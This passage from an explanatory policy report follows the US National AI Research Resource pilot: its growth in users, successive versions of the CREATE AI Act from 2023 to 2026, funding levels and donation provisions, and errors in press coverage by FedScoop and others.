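|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | FedScoop, from the pilot's website | More than 340 research projects |
| September 2025 | NSF | More than 400 research teams and educators |
| Spring 2026 | NSF | More than 600 research teams and 6,000 students |
| September 2026 | NSF | More than 800 research projects and "thousands" of innovators and students |
| September 2026 | Bruch | About 900 research teams and educators |

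The last two figures came out on the same day and probably differ because Bruch's includes educators. The units also vary elsewhere in the table. Even so, the total roughly doubled between September 2025 and September 2026, and the pilot has reached all 50 states. That is good evidence of demand and of NSF's ability to handle many more requests than it did in 2024.

The totals give little idea of how much computing anyone received. A Cornell University team used a starter allocation to build KnotGym, a simulated environment that tests whether AI systems can tie and untie knots. The team found that performance fell as the knots became more complex, and presented the work at a leading AI conference. The National Deep Inference Fabric, at Northeastern University, is a service that will let researchers across the country examine the internal computations of large language models. Each could count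 as one project, and a state could join the list because of a single class.

The totals also don't include how many applicants NSF turned away or how many winners got less than they asked for. Those figures would be the best measures of whether the pilot is still short of computing. NSF says many teams could not easily have done their research without the NAIRR, which is plausible given what the computing costs, but a count of projects cannot confirm it.

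Pledges are an even less reliable measure of use. Vocareum, an education company, offered notebooks and cloud resources for 20,000 students, more than three times the 6,000 that NSF had counted across the whole pilot by spring 2026. If each of Bruch's 900 teams had ten members, which is probably too high, the pilot would have served about 15,000 people, including those 6,000 students. The task force had wanted enough capacity at the start for 50,000 people.

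## Bills and money in Congress, 2023 to 2026

NSF has run the pilot and chosen a body to succeed it, although no law creates the NAIRR, so an NSF director could wind the programme down. The CREATE AI Act as first introduced would have required NSF to establish the NAIRR within a year of enactment, though Congress could still have underfunded it.

A law could also settle practical matters, such as who may use the resource and whether other agencies may give it machines or money. The Senate's latest version of the *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would let NSF charge some users fees and spend the proceeds without a further appropriation. Agencies normally have to hand such receipts to the Treasury. An authorization can also name a yearly sum, which supporters can then urge the appropriations committees to provide, but only one version of the act has included one.

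### The $430 million that FedScoop left out

Four senators, two from each party, introduced the act on 27 July 2023, according to the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2024). Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, led the House version, which had 66 co-sponsors. Neither bill specified a funding amount. The Senate Commerce Committee approved its version on 31 July 2024, Axios reported.

The House Science Committee followed on 11 September 2024 and added money. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, offered a substitute (a full replacement text) that authorized $430 million a year for fiscal years 2025 to 2030, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024). That comes to $2.58 billion over six years, so the committee had endorsed almost exactly the task force's price.

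FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills passed* covers the same meeting but does not mention the $430 million a year for the NAIRR. The omission is odd because FedScoop spent several paragraphs on an argument over whether a much smaller sum, $10 million, was enough for the AI Safety Institute, a federal body that another of the bills would have authorized. FedScoop noted that the two chambers would have to resolve some differences between their bills, but it did not report that the Senate's CREATE AI Act contained no spending figure, which was probably the most important difference.

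Axios wrote that the act was now ready for floor action in both chambers. That was slightly early for the Senate bill, which Commerce Committee chair Maria Cantwell did not formally report until 17 December 2024, 17 days before that Congress ended. Neither chamber voted on the act, and both bills expired. DLA Piper had warned in September that Congress might run out of time to pass them, though it thought they could still pass in a session after the election or as part of a year-end package.

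### Thirty million dollars, and for how long

Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser and the director of OSTP, told an audience in Washington that the NAIRR needed to "not only get authorized, but appropriated", and that even then it would be "just table stakes" for a much larger research effort. She said legislators were moving towards $2.6 billion over six years, which suggests that she spoke after the House committee's vote. She called that sum "so much better" than the $30 million then appropriated to NSF for the pilot.

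FedScoop's *OSTP director renews calls for more NAIRR, AI R&D funding* reports all this accurately, but it gives the proposal's six-year total alongside the pilot's $30 million without stating what period the $30 million covers. The total is about 87 times the pilot's money. The right comparison is per year. The proposal averages about $430 million a year, which is about 14 times the pilot's annual funding if the $30 million was for one year and about 29 times if it had to last the planned two years. One year is more likely, because Congress later provided the same amount for a single fiscal year.

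The word "appropriated" may also have been imprecise, since Congress had still provided no money specifically for the NAIRR in April 2024. NSF may have set aside $30 million from its general budget.

In July 2025, the Senate's appropriations committee proposed $30 million for the pilot for fiscal year 2026, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). The final agreement between the chambers kept that figure, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that backs the CREATE AI Act, welcomed the money as "new appropriations" in a statement by MacKenzie in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*. If Prabhakar's figure was yearly, though, the pilot's funding had not grown.

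Congress funded the NAIRR without authorizing it, but the sum is small, at 7 percent of $430 million and about a third of one percent of NSF's budget. It is four times the Operations Center's average yearly cost, but only 8 percent of the $375 million a year that the task force wanted for machines.

### The donation clause of 2025

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced the act in the House on 26 March 2025 as H.R. 2385. The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) replaces the $430 million with a one-sentence section on funding that allows the NAIRR to accept and use "donations of cash, services, and personal property from the private sector".

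MeriTalk later described the result as a NAIRR funded by donations from agencies and industry "instead of new federal appropriations". That is fair as an account of the politics but overstates the bill's text. Under the bill, the NAIRR's resources are "subject to the availability of appropriations", and NSF must base the free tier of access partly on appropriated funds, so the drafters evidently expected Congress to provide some money. The 2023 Senate bill had already allowed agencies to supply resources or money, and companies had been contributing services to the pilot for more than a year, so the new element was private donations of cash.

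The Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* quotes the sponsors' argument that the NAIRR could have its effect "without requiring a massive new federal expenditure". They expected partners to contribute cloud computing, datasets, storage, models and teaching tools, using infrastructure that already existed. The pilot is decent evidence that this can work on a small scale. A bill with no price tag is also easier to pass when the administration wants to halve NSF's budget. But cash would be more flexible than cloud credits.

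CRA worried that if the appropriations did not come, NSF would have to take money from its other programmes to meet a legal duty to run the NAIRR. It thought private gifts were unlikely to make up the difference, and even asked whether maintaining the programme without federal support was prudent. The worry is well founded, because NSF had launched the pilot out of its existing budget. Donors would also have to give far more than they have pledged. If the $50 million that Nvidia and Microsoft pledged in 2024 was spread over two years, reaching $430 million would take about 17 times as much each year.

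The bill also has few safeguards for donations. The funding section does not limit the size of a gift or the conditions a donor may attach. The bill requires a public summary of the "categories of sources" that supply the NAIRR, but this would not require NSF to name the donors. An ethics review would cover the resources, but a company could still decide which subjects its money supported, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done with their credits.

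FedScoop's story on the reintroduction does not mention the donation clause or the missing $430 million. It quotes Panchanathan saying that federal investment would help the project scale, so a reader could easily have concluded that the bill provided that investment.

### Three texts in 2026

The senators introduced another bill, S. 4441, on 29 April 2026, this time with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, as lead sponsor. It is much shorter than the House bill and drops the interagency steering committee. It puts the NAIRR under a programme office inside NSF, which would take in-kind contributions from agencies, states and non-governmental bodies. It specifies no funding amount and has no clause on cash gifts. The bill would also create an outside committee to advise on the NAIRR and NSF's other computing infrastructure. This committee would partly replace the advisers NSF dismissed in April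 2025, but it would be exempt from the law that normally requires such committees to open their meetings and records to the public.

FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* gets several dates wrong:

| FedScoop's account | The record |
|---|---|
| The pilot launched in 2023 | Biden signed the order in October 2023, and NSF launched the pilot on 24 January 2024 |
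| The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill "last year", which would be 2025 | It approved the earlier bill on 31 July 2024 |
| The House bill dated from "nearly a year ago" | Obernolte introduced it 13 months earlier |

FedScoop's most important error was to suggest that the committee had already approved S. 4441. The 2024 approval was for an earlier bill that had since expired, and S. 4441 had only just gone to the committee. FedScoop also attributed provisions of the 2025 House bill to S. 4441, including an "AI data commons" and testbeds run with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. S. 4441 mentions neither the commons nor the institute.

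The senators' own publicity was also unreliable. In *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), Senator Todd Young's office promised that the legislation would focus on the "safety, reliability, and trustworthiness of AI", but the word "safety" does not appear in the bill.

On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much larger bill, a draft of nearly 270 pages called the Great American AI Act, which would regulate frontier AI developers and override some state laws. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* has much else to cover and gives the NAIRR one sentence, which leaves out a large change in who could use the resource. Earlier versions admitted small businesses only if they had received federal funding. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great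 American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would admit any US-based company less than seven years old with fewer than 500 employees. A startup with hundreds of millions of dollars from investors could then compete with a community college for free computing.

The House GAAIA discussion draft kept the donation clause for the NAIRR, but it would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute. Many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get out of committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

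The NAIRR did better in a bill of its own. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved H.R. 2385 by 29 votes to none, after accepting a new substitute from Obernolte. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), posted three days before the vote, removes the section on cash donations and directs NSF to seek in-kind contributions instead. It also removes the one-year deadline. NSF's director would have to establish the NAIRR only "if" he or she finds the pilot successful, which the text does not define. These changes go well beyond the "conforming and technical changes" described in the committee's *Full Committee Markup*, the official record of the meeting.

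That condition removes much of the reason for having a law. NSF would very probably call the pilot a success, because it has since chosen an Operations Center to continue the work. But a director who wanted to end the programme could legally decline to call it a success. S. 4441 is firmer because it keeps the duty and the deadline.

None of the four recent texts sets a sum for the NAIRR. They differ in other ways:

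| Text | Private contributions | Companies that could use it | Computing reserved for safety and similar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 2385 as introduced, March 2025 | Cash, services and property | Small businesses with federal funding | "A significant percentage" |
| S. 4441, April 2026 | In-kind | Small businesses with federal funding | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Cash, services and property | Young companies with under 500 employees, and designated startups | "A significant percentage" |
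| H.R. 2385 committee substitute, June 2026 | In-kind | Small businesses with federal funding | None |

The last column shows a loss for safety research, though perhaps a modest one. The 2025 bill did not define "significant", and it let projects on any topic in the public interest count towards the share. NSF can also keep favouring safety work without a statute, as it did in the pilot's first call.

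### The arguments

Wider access is the supporters' best argument, and a House Science Committee hearing in February 2024 supplied some evidence for it. Chaouki Abdallah of Georgia Tech said that his university spent around $200 million a year on AI-related research and still struggled to meet the demand for computing. One researcher at an AI institute there had used up the institute's $1,000 monthly ChatGPT budget in a day by switching to a newer model. A dean from Oakland University in Michigan said that universities with less research money had an even harder time (McKenzie, 2024, *AI Research Advocates Seek to Democratize US Supercomputing Infrastructure*). This evidence supports funding the NAIRR, but the current bills don't provide any money. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore promised too much when it said after the 29–0 vote that the act "would finally give" researchers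 the tools they need (MacKenzie, *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*).

Competition with China has become a more prominent argument for the NAIRR. Mike Collins, a Georgia Republican, raised it at the hearing, and Young told FedScoop's readers in 2026 that the country "cannot cede leadership in AI development to China". The argument is weaker for the NAIRR than for AI research in general, because companies build the leading American models with far more computing than the NAIRR has ever had. The NAIRR would contribute mostly indirectly, through the people it trains and the ideas that academics publish.

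Supporters also want AI research to depend less on a few large companies. Lofgren said at the hearing that AI "should not be owned by the biggest companies in the world", and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, made a similar case for S. 4441. This goal is hard to reconcile with the donation model, or with its in-kind successor, because the companies with the most computing to give are the ones the sponsors want researchers to rely on less. The committee did adopt one small safeguard, an amendment by Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. The House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) directs NSF to encourage contributed resources that are open source and work across platforms. It creates no requirement, so a company offering access to a closed model could presumably ignore it.

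Open opposition is hard to find. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, asked at the hearing how Congress should decide whether $2.6 billion was the right amount. NSF's witness answered that success would mean reaching underserved researchers and supporting a variety of projects, which gives little basis for judging the amount. No member appears to have spoken against the $430 million in September 2024, yet it was missing six months later. CRA attributed this to the state of the federal budget, so the money seems to have been left out because of cost, without much public argument.

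Nobody at the hearing or the committee votes seems to have objected that the NAIRR would duplicate existing programmes. The objection would have been reasonable, because NSF and the Department of Energy already paid for the supercomputers the pilot began with. The task force answered that one portal would make scattered machines easier to reach. That is a good reason to fund an operations center, but not enough by itself to justify billions of dollars in new hardware.

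### Where the bills stood at the end of 2026

In early September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB2385* listed 35 sponsors for H.R. 2385, 26 of them Democrats, and no action after the June vote. Another tracker, PolicyRisk's *CREATE AI Act*, still listed S. 4441 only as introduced. On 28 September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to do much about AI before the November elections. There is no sign of a floor vote on either bill since. Both will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first, most plausibly as part of a larger package. If they expire, the sponsors would have to begin a third attempt.

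Funding for 2027 is no more certain. The House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill 32 to 28 on 13 May 2026, O'Toole reported in *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*. It would give NSF $7 billion, 20 percent less than in 2026 but well above the administration's request. COSSA, an association of social science groups, gave no figure for the NAIRR in its *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026). It reported that the committee told NSF to prioritize AI research, and it considered the bill unlikely to become law. AIP reported that a coalition of science groups asked for $9.9 billion for NSF instead and listed the NAIRR, "currently in a small pilot phase", among the things NSF had to maintain.

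Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October. A search in early December found neither a Senate figure for the NAIRR nor a final spending bill for NSF, so it is unclear whether the pilot's $30 million will continue.
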